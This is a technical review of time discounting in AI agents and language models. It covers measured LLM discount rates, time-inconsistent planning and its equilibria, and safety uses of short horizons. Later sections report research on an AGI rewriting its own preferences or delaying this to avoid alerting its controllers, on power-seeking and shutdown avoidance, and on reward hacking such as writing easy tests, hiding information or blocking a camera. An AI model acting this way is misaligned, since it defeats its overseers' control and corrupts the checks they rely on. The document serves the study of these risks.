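The study also didn't compare exponential discounting with any other form. A leaving time depends on rewards at many delays, so a hyperbolic agent with a suitable k might leave at the same moment as an exponential one. Accounting for risk sensitivity also reduced the apparent overstaying in similar laboratory tasks with humans and other primates. Choices between single rewards at several delays would test the shape of the discount curve more directly, but recent experiments of that kind, such as those in *Utility Engineering* (2025), have mostly used language models.

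### A planner with a known discount function

A measurement method is easier to check on an agent whose discount function is known. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues gave several discount functions to a planner that knows its environment and chooses actions by searching through possible futures. The planner doesn't learn, so its behaviour reflects only its discount function and the quality of its search.

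The planner could take a reward of 4 at every step, or pass up five of these rewards and collect 1,000 on the sixth step. It always took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less, always chose the large one when γ was 0.6 or more, and chose inconsistently at 0.5. By calculation, an exact planner would switch at about 0.36. At γ = 0.5, the large reward is worth 31, compared with 8 for an endless series of small ones. Lamont and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to inaccuracies in the search. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the planner discounted more steeply than it did.

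They also recorded the planner's intended actions at each step and checked whether it carried them out. With one hyperbolic setting, κ = 1.8 (their symbol for k), it planned at every step to take one more small reward and then leave for the large one, but in 200 steps it never left. Its actions matched those of a planner that optimized only for the near future, so the two could be distinguished only by their recorded plans.

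However, the hyperbolic results are not a reliable measurement of κ. Lamont and colleagues report that the planner was short-sighted at lower values of κ and far-sighted at higher ones, but in their formula a higher κ means steeper discounting. With the rewards they used, going straight for the large reward is the better choice under the formula at every κ they tested.

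## Measured time preferences of language models

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models questionnaires about money and delay that psychologists and economists had developed for people. The results conflict. One study reports hyperbolic discounting, another finds that models choose as if they applied an annual interest rate of about 4 to 11 per cent, and a third includes a model that required less compensation for longer delays. All the rewards and delays were hypothetical.

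### The shape of the discount curve

*Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. The prompt described the options as two states of the world, asked which one the model preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour one position. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices, used it to estimate the delayed amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, and calculated the discount weight from that amount.

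They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights and compared the average errors. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only some of the models, because the main analysis left out any whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. Most of those left out were probably smaller models, which had less coherent preferences elsewhere in the paper.

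The paper concludes from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The shape alone doesn't support this, because the weight at any delay also depends on k. Suppose one model discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per month and another discounts exponentially by 1 per cent per month. At 60 months, the longest delay in the experiment, the hyperbolic model gives a reward 14 per cent of its full weight and the exponential model gives it 55 per cent. The hyperbolic model gives the reward more weight only at delays beyond about 30 years. A hyperbola puts more weight on the distant future than an exponential curve that starts equally steeply, but the initial steepness can differ between models.

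The shape also depends on how a model values money. In another experiment in the same paper, the value that models placed on different quantities of a good often grew with the logarithm of the quantity. Suppose this is true of dollars, and let c be the model's value for $1,000. If M is the multiple of $1,000 that the model needs after a delay t, a model that discounts value hyperbolically is indifferent when

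c = (c + ln M)/(1 + kt).

This gives ln M = ckt, so the measured weight 1/M is e^(−ckt), an exponential curve. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve in dollars is therefore direct evidence of hyperbolic discounting only if the model's utility is roughly proportional to the amount of money.

### How steeply models discount

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was choosing for a user. The options were $100 now or a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years, and the model had to explain its choice. The later amounts rose in small steps, for example from $100.10 to $105 for one month and from $111 to $250 for five years. They asked each question 20 times, half of them in reverse order, for a total of 4,800 questions per model.

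At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year, so a consistent model would take the $100 if the later offer was lower and wait if it was higher. Each interest rate implies a cutoff like this for every delay. Fish and colleagues tried every rate from 0 to 20 per cent in steps of 0.1 points and chose the one whose cutoffs came closest to the model's choices. They used the remaining gap to calculate a reliability score, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for a model that chooses at random.

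The study tested 16 models. The implied rate was lowest for GPT-5 mini, at 3.8 per cent, and highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 11.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 11.3 per cent, and no other model exceeded 7.5 per cent. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. Implied rates showed no common trend across versions, so a rate measured on one version is a poor guide to the next. The rate fell from 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

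To check that models could do the arithmetic, Fish and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a stated interest rate. They used rates from 1 to 20 per cent and offers just above and below the correct cutoff. The 15 models given this test chose correctly in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the differences in the main experiment.

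The method fits a single rate to all four delays, so it doesn't compare exponential with hyperbolic discounting. A single rate can also hide differences between delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's reliability was at least 0.89 at each delay taken separately but only 0.84 overall, partly because it was less patient at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that it may have allowed for the inconvenience of arranging a later payment. If a model applies 5 per cent interest and adds a fixed $1 for this inconvenience, its implied annual rate is 16.9 per cent at one month, 6.0 per cent at one year and 5.2 per cent at five years. The falling rate looks like hyperbolic discounting, although the interest rate is constant.

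*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports much steeper discounting. The researchers used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller amount today and a larger one some days later. They found k below 0.005 per day for language models, three to eight times lower than the value of about 0.013 for people. The table converts these values, and the extremes from *EconEvals*, to weights at the same delays.

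| Source of the estimate | Weight at 30 days | Weight at 180 days | Weight at one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fish and colleagues, lowest rate (3.8%) | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Fish and colleagues, highest rate (11.4%) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 27-choice questionnaire, k eight times below the human value | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 27-choice questionnaire, k three times below the human value | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
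| People, k = 0.013 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Models that seem patient compared with people can still want far more than bank interest to wait. Even the lowest k in the table implies that a model would need about $159 in a year to give up $100 now, whereas the least patient model in *EconEvals* would need about $112.

### Answers that don't follow the delay

A discount function makes sense only if a model needs more money for longer waits. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this with choices such as $11 today or $25 in 7 days. The later amounts in their first set of questions were $25, $55 and $85, with delays of 7 to 180 days. A second set used amounts from $6 to $57 and sometimes delayed both rewards. They described each choice by its delay d and its premium r, the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the earlier one, and fitted

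P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

If a model discounts, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive, so that the premium at which it is indifferent, −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂, rises with the delay. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the fitted premium fell as the delay grew. Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays with its reasoning mode on or off.

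These questions are too coarse to measure a very patient model. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a premium of only 2.5 per cent justifies a 180-day wait, and nearly all the offers exceeded that. A model with this rate would wait in almost every trial, so a few stray answers could determine the slope of its fitted surface. Such a surface is weak evidence that a model would accept less money for a longer wait, but it shows that the fitted numbers don't describe a discount function.

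*Temporal Preference Concepts* includes a test that any reasonable discount function would pass. In 960 investment prompts, the model could choose $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years for the result. With such a deadline, the larger sum arrives too late and is worth nothing for this purpose, however patient the model is.

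A version of Qwen3-4B without a reasoning mode still chose the larger sum in 47 to 53 per cent of these cases. Its choice depended on the order of the options in the prompt, and changing the size of the larger sum had almost no effect. A model that always picks the first option will choose the late payment half the time if the researchers balance the order, so the near-even split came from position rather than indifference. The same model had given stable answers when the prompt set no deadline, so passing a test of order effects on simple choices didn't show that it understood time.

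The researchers also tested 29 other models, scoring how often each chose the payment that could arrive in time. Only large commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, scored 95 to 100 per cent. A high score can be misleading, because a model that always takes the earlier payment also passes. The smaller Claude models appear to have used a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons.

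### Changing the answers

Some models become more or less patient when a prompt tells them to. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small amounts, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to return only the number of the first choice where it would switch to the later payment. From this number, the researchers calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

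They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the average discount factors. The largest possible difference was 0.33. Of the twelve models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which have reasoning abilities, came close to it. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and grok-3 and gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the prompt.

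DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told they were living through a disaster. Telling models that they were a person in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect on any of them. The two models' flexibility is useful if an assistant has to represent users with different goals. It also means that a single discount factor describes either model only under a particular prompt.

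Reasoning before answering can make a model more or less patient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Tak and colleagues found that switching Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on or off changed how much extra money it required to accept a given delay. More reasoning therefore doesn't simply remove errors and reveal one underlying discount rate, at least in models of this size.

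*Temporal Preference Concepts* also changed the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text. The paper trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term choices by these activations. The classifier was most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2 per cent. The paper then added the direction the classifier had found to the activations as the model answered.

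Adding the direction worked best at layers 19 to 22, some distance below the layer where the information was easiest to read. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of a long-term answer to 77 per cent. Subtracting the direction made short-term answers more likely. Strengths slightly above the best setting began to reduce the quality of the text.

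This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between activations and choices, but it doesn't show that the researchers changed a discount rate. The model's open-ended answers shifted between handling immediate emergencies and making strategic plans, which could reflect a change in urgency or style. The activations were also ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries, while the model read the prompt, but formed just two groups, short and long, as its answer began. Since the prompts offered only two options, the groups may just reflect which one the model was choosing. Measuring indifference points at several delays, with and without the added direction, would show whether the discount curve had moved.

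### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because the studies used different models, and the larger ones generally gave more orderly answers. The irregular surfaces and missed deadlines come mostly from small open models, while all the models in *EconEvals* were commercial. But GPT-4o appears in three of the studies and gave different results in each. It showed a smooth hyperbolic curve in *Utility Engineering*, an interest rate of 6.7 per cent with a reliability of 0.87 in *EconEvals*, and scattered answers in the test by Mazyaki and colleagues. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but their questions also differed in important ways.

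The answer format can affect the measured discount factor. Comparing two payments and naming one is easier for a model than working through eight choices and returning only a row number. If the model miscounts the rows, the calculated discount factor changes even if its preference hasn't. *EconEvals* also asked for an explanation, so models without a reasoning mode could still work through the problem in their answer.

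The range of offers also limits which rates a test can measure. Someone who prefers 19 cents now to 20 cents in four weeks has an annual interest rate of at least 67 per cent. A model that applied GPT-4o's 6.7 per cent would therefore choose the later payment in this offer and in any steeper one on the list, so the list can't distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 50 per cent. *EconEvals* has the opposite limit, because its fit considers no rate above 20 per cent. Its high reliability scores suggest that most models switched within that range.

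Researchers also handled inconsistent answers differently. *Utility Engineering* left models that gave them out of the main analysis, Fish and colleagues kept these models and reported how inconsistent they were, and Tak and colleagues fitted a surface to every model's answers. A model with no stable discount function would be missing from the first set of results, have a low reliability score in the second, and produce a strange surface in the third. Reporting the inconsistency is the most informative choice because readers can then judge whether the estimated discount rate is meaningful.

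Small changes in wording may matter less than these differences in design. Fish and colleagues repeated their test on six models with 36 names for the user. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the implied interest rate, and the name had no significant effect. But adding a name is a mild change that leaves the amounts, the format and the model's role as they were. Fish and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the interest rates carry over to other settings.

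### What the answers measure

A model's answer need not express its own time preference. In *EconEvals*, the model advises a user, and a sensible adviser would consider what the user could do with the money. If the user can save and borrow at 5 per cent, the option with the higher present value at that rate is better for them however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the later payment and spend the money now. The implied rates of 4 to 7 per cent for most models could therefore reflect assumptions about ordinary interest rates. The test with a stated rate is compatible with this reading, since models apply the user's rate when they know it.

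The model may also doubt that the later payment will arrive. Sozou argued that uncertainty about a constant risk of non-payment can produce a hyperbolic discount curve without any preference for earlier rewards. Experimenters could test both explanations by telling the model that payment is certain and that the money can't earn interest. If the model then stopped discounting, its beliefs about risk and interest would probably be the cause.

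The models may also be imitating people. They learn from text written by people, who often discount hyperbolically, and from descriptions of the experiments that established this. Two results give this explanation some support. Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose differently for men's and women's names, in the direction that a large international survey had found for people, and DeepSeek-reasoner became impatient when told to imagine a disaster. But the models that took the 27-choice questionnaire were several times more patient than people, so they weren't copying the average human answer. They could still have been copying the more patient answers that people give when they write about saving and investment.

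None of these tests measures the γ or λ used to train the model. Delays are in tokens during training but in days or years in the questions. In *Utility Engineering*, the model writes one letter whether it chooses $1,000 now or $2,000 in five years, so a per-token discount or the decay from λ would reduce any training reward equally for both answers. A model can therefore give patient or impatient answers about money whether it was trained with γ = 1 or a lower γ. Testing for an effect of γ would require varying the number of tokens or actions before the reward, in tasks like those the model trained on.

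That requires a task with a real delay. *Temporal Preference Concepts* suggests that future work use tasks in which a model acts over many turns. For example, an agent could submit a partial result now for 1 point or wait 200 steps for a program to finish and receive 1.5 points. Waiting takes no skill, so submitting early would not reflect doubt about the agent's own ability. The agent might still submit early because it expects the program to crash or the session to end, so the experimenter would need to vary those risks separately.

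## Effects on planning and on the stability of preferences

An agent with inconsistent discount weights can be naive, committed or sophisticated. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, expects to follow it, and picks a new one at the next step. A committed agent binds itself to its first plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes the best action given that prediction. These agents can earn different rewards in the same task even if they have the same discount function.

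### One decision and three agents

Economists often study such agents with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits to David Laibson. It multiplies every future reward by an extra factor σ between 0 and 1:

d(0) = 1 and d(t) = σγᵗ for t ≥ 1.

With σ = 0.5 and γ = 1, an immediate reward has weight 1 and every later reward has weight 0.5. Suppose an agent with these weights can take only one reward: 4 at step 0, 6 at step 1 or 10 at step 2. At step 0, these are worth 4, 3 and 5, so the best plan is to wait for the 10. At step 1, the 6 is immediate and the 10 is still worth only 5, so the agent now prefers the 6.

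| Agent | What it does | Reward | Value by the weights at step 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Waits for the 10, then takes the 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 4 immediately | 4 | 4 |
| Committed | Waits for the 10 and gets it | 10 | 5 |

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would take the 6 at step 1, so its only options at step 0 are 4 now or 6 later, and it prefers the 4. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with the same structure, in which the naive agent gets a value of 5, the sophisticated one 8 and the committed one 9.

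If the designer cares about total reward, the sophisticated agent's foresight makes it the worst of the three, because it gives up 2 points to avoid an outcome that ranks last only under its step 0 weights.

To get the reward of 10, the agent needs something that stops it from taking the reward of 6. At step 0, the sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1 point for this, because it would raise the value of its future rewards from 4 to 5. The naive agent would give up nothing because it already expects to get the 10.

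*Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves that a committed agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs a special rule only for its first action, at step 0. From step 1 onwards, its weights are σγ, σγ², σγ³ and so on, a fixed multiple of exponential weights, so the best plan is to follow the ordinary optimal policy for γ after the first action. Eshwar's algorithm learns ordinary Q-values Z for γ and, for the first step, picks the action with the highest (1 − σ)r + σZ, where r is the immediate reward.

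### The equilibrium of a sophisticated agent

A sophisticated agent's problem resembles a game in which a different player, with its own discount weights, moves at each step. A policy is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if no player, in any situation that could arise, would gain by changing its action while the others follow the policy. In a task with a last step, the agent can find such a policy by working backwards from that step, as in the example.

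An endless task has no last step from which to solve it backwards. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the value of the distant future shrinks to zero. The last condition holds if the discount weights have a finite sum. They cut the task off at later and later steps, solve each shortened task backwards, and show that a subsequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium of the endless task.

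There may be several equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two in the leaving example, where a naive agent with a two-step window never collects its growing reward. In one, the agent would leave at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. If it expects to leave at the next step, it waits, because the next reward is larger. If it expects to wait at the next step, it leaves now, because it sees no other reward within its window. It therefore collects 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second, depending on the equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to choose consistent discounting. There can also be far more than two equilibria. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* cites an economic growth model with a continuum of them.

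Restricting the agent to stationary policies causes a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) uses a task with two states, σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. In state 1, the agent can move to state 2 for no reward, or take a reward of 2 and reach state 2 only half the time. State 2 pays 17 and returns the agent to state 1. The table shows the value of each action in state 1 for three ways the agent might behave there later.

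| Later behaviour in state 1 | Value of moving on now | Value of taking the 2 now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always moves on | 18.89 | 19.00 |
| Always takes the 2 | 16.86 | 16.71 |
| Picks either with equal probability | 18.00 | 18.00 |

The agent should take the 2 now if it expects to move on in future, and move on now if it expects to take the 2 in future, so neither fixed rule is an equilibrium, but choosing at random is. The committed agent takes the 2 once and moves on from then on, for a value of 19.00. The naive agent makes this plan anew on every visit, so it always takes the 2 and gets 16.71.

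This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, because Lattimore and Hutter's policies can depend on the agent's whole history, even though they never choose at random. The agent could, for instance, act differently on different visits to state 1.

### Learning an equilibrium

Eshwar and colleagues describe their method as the first to learn a stationary equilibrium from experience, without a model of the environment. It keeps an estimate W for each pair of state and action, and moves it towards the target

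r − (1 − σ)γr′ + γW′,

where r′ is the next reward and W′ is the estimate for the next state and action. W′ gives the next reward full weight. Seen from the current step, that reward should have weight σγ and not γ, so the target subtracts the difference. The method also makes actions with above-average estimates more likely, and it changes the policy faster than the estimates.

An ordinary policy gradient method would search for the stationary policy with the highest value. In the two-state task, that policy is to always move on, which has a value of 18.89, but the agent would have a reason to depart from it on every visit. Eshwar and colleagues prove that if their method converges, it converges to an equilibrium. They don't prove that it converges, although it found equilibria in a small inventory problem.

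*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) shows that a related method, policy iteration, can fail to converge. The method calculates the value of continuing under the current policy, derives a new policy from that value, and repeats. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from being fully predictable.

In one example, an agent loses 2 at each step that it spends in a bad state. It can leave for good, but it loses another 4 when it does. Its discount function is the average of 0.99ᵗ and 0.01ᵗ. If the agent expects to leave at the next step, it values being in the bad state then at about −3. That is a smaller loss than the 4 for leaving now, so policy iteration switches to staying. But a policy of nearly always staying has a continuation value of about −51, so policy iteration switches back to leaving immediately, and the cycle repeats. It never reaches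 the only equilibrium, which is to leave with a probability of about 48 per cent at each step.

Cao and Wang prove that the method converges if the discounting is strong enough for the size of the randomness bonus. In a test with six states, an even mix of the discount factors 0.85 and 0.10 converged.

These results apply to the agents that add values learned at several discount factors. Suppose such an agent keeps its weights fixed, picks each action by the combined value, and trains every value function on the actions it will take. If its values become accurate, its policy is a stationary equilibrium, so the agent is sophisticated even though it was not designed to predict its own choices. If each value function instead assumes the future actions that are best under its own discount factor, as in ordinary Q-learning, the agent may not take those actions, which makes it closer to a naive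 agent.

Exact solutions are also hard to compute. Gan, in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, shows that an equilibrium exists for agents whose discount factor changes over time, but that finding one is EXPTIME-hard. In the worst case, any algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An approximate equilibrium, in which the agent could gain at most a small amount by deviating at any step, exists under weaker conditions. For agents that act in continuous time, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria as very limited.

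### A planner that kept postponing

Lamont and colleagues also used their planner to test whether an agent carries out its own plans. The planner chose between a reward of 4 at every step and a reward of 1,000 after six steps. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. With exponential and hyperbolic discounting, it ran 10,000 simulations per decision and looked ten steps ahead. With power discounting, it ran 100,000 simulations per decision and looked seven steps ahead.

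The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier.

| Discount function | Behaviour over 200 steps | Inconsistent actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, γ up to 0.4 | Takes every small reward | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Switches irregularly | 0 |
| Exponential, γ from 0.6 | Always goes for the large reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Plans to leave after one more small reward, but never does | 200 |
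| Hyperbolic, other κ from 1 to 3 | Always small or always large | 0 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | Small rewards for about 100 steps, then increasingly the large one | 0 |

Only the hyperbolic planner with κ = 1.8 kept postponing its plan. The power planner changed its behaviour but kept to its plans, as the consistency theorem predicts for weights tied to fixed dates. It earned 15,412 in total, compared with 33,000 for always going for the large reward and 792 for never doing so.

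The test gave a count of zero for γ = 0.5 even though the planner's behaviour was erratic. It compares each action only with the plan made one step before, so it misses slower changes in the plan.

The conference version of the paper reverses the puzzling effect of κ, with short-sighted behaviour from κ = 1.8 upwards. That agrees better with the formula, but it still doesn't explain why the planner was short-sighted at all with these rewards. The power result has the same problem, because at the first step the large reward is worth about 164 and six small ones together about 10, so an exact planner would not spend 100 steps on small rewards. The search or the software must have contributed to both results.

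Hyperbolic discounting can still cause this kind of postponement without any error. If the large reward were 150 instead of 1,000, an exact planner with κ = 1.8 would value leaving immediately at 15.0 and leaving after one more small reward at 16.7. It would make the same comparison at every step and never leave.

### Constraining or rewriting a later self

An agent that can foresee abandoning its plan has a reason to prevent this. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability or better across most tasks. Its example is an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t), where t is in days. On Monday, the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 immediately and one of 30 on Wednesday. That day, it values these rewards at 8 and 10, so it wants to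 wait. On Tuesday, it would value them at 16 and 15, so it would take the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent would treat its later selves partly as other agents whose behaviour it wants to influence. It could bind them by outside means, or even reduce their intelligence, resources or information so that they had to rely on its instructions. It could also rewrite its discount function to

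1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the time since the rewrite. If the agent does this on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 is then worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, the same as on Monday, so the agent waits.

They also list reasons why an agent might not rewrite itself. Its designers may have made this impossible, or it may dislike changing its preferences. It may have other ways to bind itself. It may put off the change to avoid alerting the people who control it, or because it has better uses for its time. Finally, relativity makes elapsed time depend on how the agent moves, which complicates a rule based on m.

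The argument holds only if the agent foresees the conflict, as a rational agent with an accurate model of its own choices would. The naive agent in the three-step example does not foresee it, because its value estimates assume that it will follow its present plan. It would therefore neither give up reward for a binding device nor rewrite itself.

The agent must also be able to bind itself without giving up too much reward. On Monday, it gains 2 by holding its later self to the plan, so it should give up no more than 2 by Monday's weights. If the sacrifice is immediate and the benefits come later, the agent may put off binding. Cao and Wang's agent, which can give up 4 to stop losing 2 at every step, has this kind of problem. A naive version would always intend to make the sacrifice at the next step.

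The conflict must also come from the agent's preferences and not from a change in its beliefs. An agent that starts with an exponential prior on its hazard, with mean 1, and updates it after surviving m steps has the same weights as the rewritten ones, 1/(1 + t + m), up to a constant factor. So if an agent discounts by 1/(1 + t) only because it is unsure how long it will survive, ordinary updating already keeps it to its plan, and it gains nothing from rewriting its preferences. If an agent changes its plan because its forecasts improve, binding itself to the old plan would leave it worse off.

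Offering an agent the option to give up some reward to restrict its later choices can therefore help identify the cause of a reversal. If the agent accepts, and the restriction has no other use to it, it probably foresees a conflict of preferences. A refusal is harder to interpret, since it could come from a naive agent, an updating agent or an agent that expects to learn more.

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most forms of discounting are. This assumes that the agent restarts its discount curve at every step. Any curve gives consistent plans if its weights stay tied to fixed dates, so counting the possible curves doesn't show how likely inconsistency is. Miller and Yampolskiy advise designers to choose consistent preferences where they can. This advice doesn't depend on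 the claim, and its main benefit is that an agent's present plans become a better guide to its later behaviour.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

A designer might give an agent a short horizon to limit its interest in lasting resources or influence. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and can start a project that gives it no reward for 100 steps and then 3 per step forever. It can't interrupt the project once it has begun. With exponential discounting, the project is worthwhile only if 3γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.989. With γ = 0.9, the project would have to multiply the agent's reward per step by about 38,000 to be worthwhile.

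*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and co-authors, 2021) gives a general account of such incentives. It defines a state's power as the value an optimal agent can obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions, and proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

A small example shows how this depends on γ. An agent can enter a final room, such as being switched off, or a hall that leads to three other final rooms. It earns a fixed reward at every step in each place, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the hall is the better choice is

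(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 0.5 + 0.25γ.

The chance is about 75 per cent for γ = 0.99 but only 52.5 per cent for γ = 0.1. A short-sighted agent mostly compares the rewards of the first room and the hall, because the extra options come too late to matter much.

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments with rewards that depend on the state. One theorem about keeping options open holds at every γ, but only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one with the same timing. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. The theorems describe most reward functions, but they don't identify which one a particular training process will produce. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to many decision rules that are not optimal, but their result still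 concerns how behaviour varies across possible goals.

A low γ also has drawbacks. It makes the agent ignore delayed harm as well as delayed gain. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 1,000 that comes 100 steps later is discounted to less than 0.03. A low γ also doesn't stop the agent from seeking resources that it can gain and use within a few steps. And because γ applies per step, the same value gives a much longer horizon in real time if each step is a day's work than if it is a single key press.

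### Myopic training with approval

An agent that considers only immediate reward can't do tasks that need preparation. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this called *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). The agent learns each action from the reward at that step plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions.

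With MONA, the agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and it earned reward when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, the model got no credit from the later reward for making the tests easy, and it did not learn to do so. MONA had similar benefits in a task where a model could pass hidden information to its later step, and in a grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect extra reward.

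MONA doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a flaw in the reward within a single step. It may also perform worse than ordinary training when the overseer fails to recognise a good plan. The experiments are small, with two steps in the language model tasks, so they don't show how much performance designers would lose in long tasks.

### Long horizons that remain

The agent's horizon may be longer than the designer thinks. Suppose an agent puts 99 per cent of its weight on γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent on γ = 0.999. A constant income that never ends is worth 100 times as much at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9. About 45 per cent of the agent's total discount weight therefore lies beyond step 100, where an agent with γ = 0.9 alone has almost none. In the project example, this agent needs its income to rise by a factor of only 2.2, compared with 38,000 for γ = 0.9 alone.

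Whether the agent starts the project depends on how it handles its inconsistency. With a final income of 3 per step, starting now is worth 27.1 and never starting is worth 19.9, but the best plan is to collect the present income for 39 more steps and then start. A naive agent makes this plan again at every step, so it never starts. A committed agent starts at step 39, and so does an agent that lets its weights change with elapsed time, as Moghimi and colleagues propose. A sophisticated agent starts immediately if it expects it would otherwise never start.

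Naive postponement is therefore an accidental safeguard here, but an unreliable one, because it would disappear if the agent were made consistent or learned to predict its own behaviour. A designer who wants a short horizon can instead cap the largest discount factor in the mix.

Training may also reward long-run effects that the agent's own γ excludes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike trained learners to maximize only immediate reward in a task where giving up some reward now led to more at the next step. A myopic learner should never make this sacrifice, but the learners sometimes came to make it when an outer loop repeatedly copied those with the best scores.

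For example, suppose an action reduces the current reward by 1 and increases the next step's reward by 3. With γ = 0, the inner algorithm discourages it. But over ten steps, a learner that always takes this action loses 10 and gains 27, so it scores 17 more than a learner that never does. An outer loop that compares ten-step scores will favour the action. The outer loop's evaluation period therefore acts as a second horizon, which a designer who looked only at γ would miss.

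Krueger and co-authors also proposed a remedy in which the learners regularly swap environments. If they swap after every step in the example, the extra 3 goes to another learner, and the learner whose action produced it scores 1 less per step than it would have otherwise. Swapping removed the problem in their tests. It requires several copies of the environment that don't affect one another, which a designer may not have if all the learners deal with the same users or the same market.

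An outer loop also gives a weaker signal than the inner loop, since it acts less often and can select only among behaviours that the learners already show. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect, but still some effect. MONA faces the same risk if its designers adjust the approval to match long-run results, or train several agents and keep the one with the best results over a month. To test for the effect, they could keep γ fixed and lengthen the outer loop's evaluation period. If the agents then sacrificed more immediate reward for later gains, the outer loop would be the likely cause.
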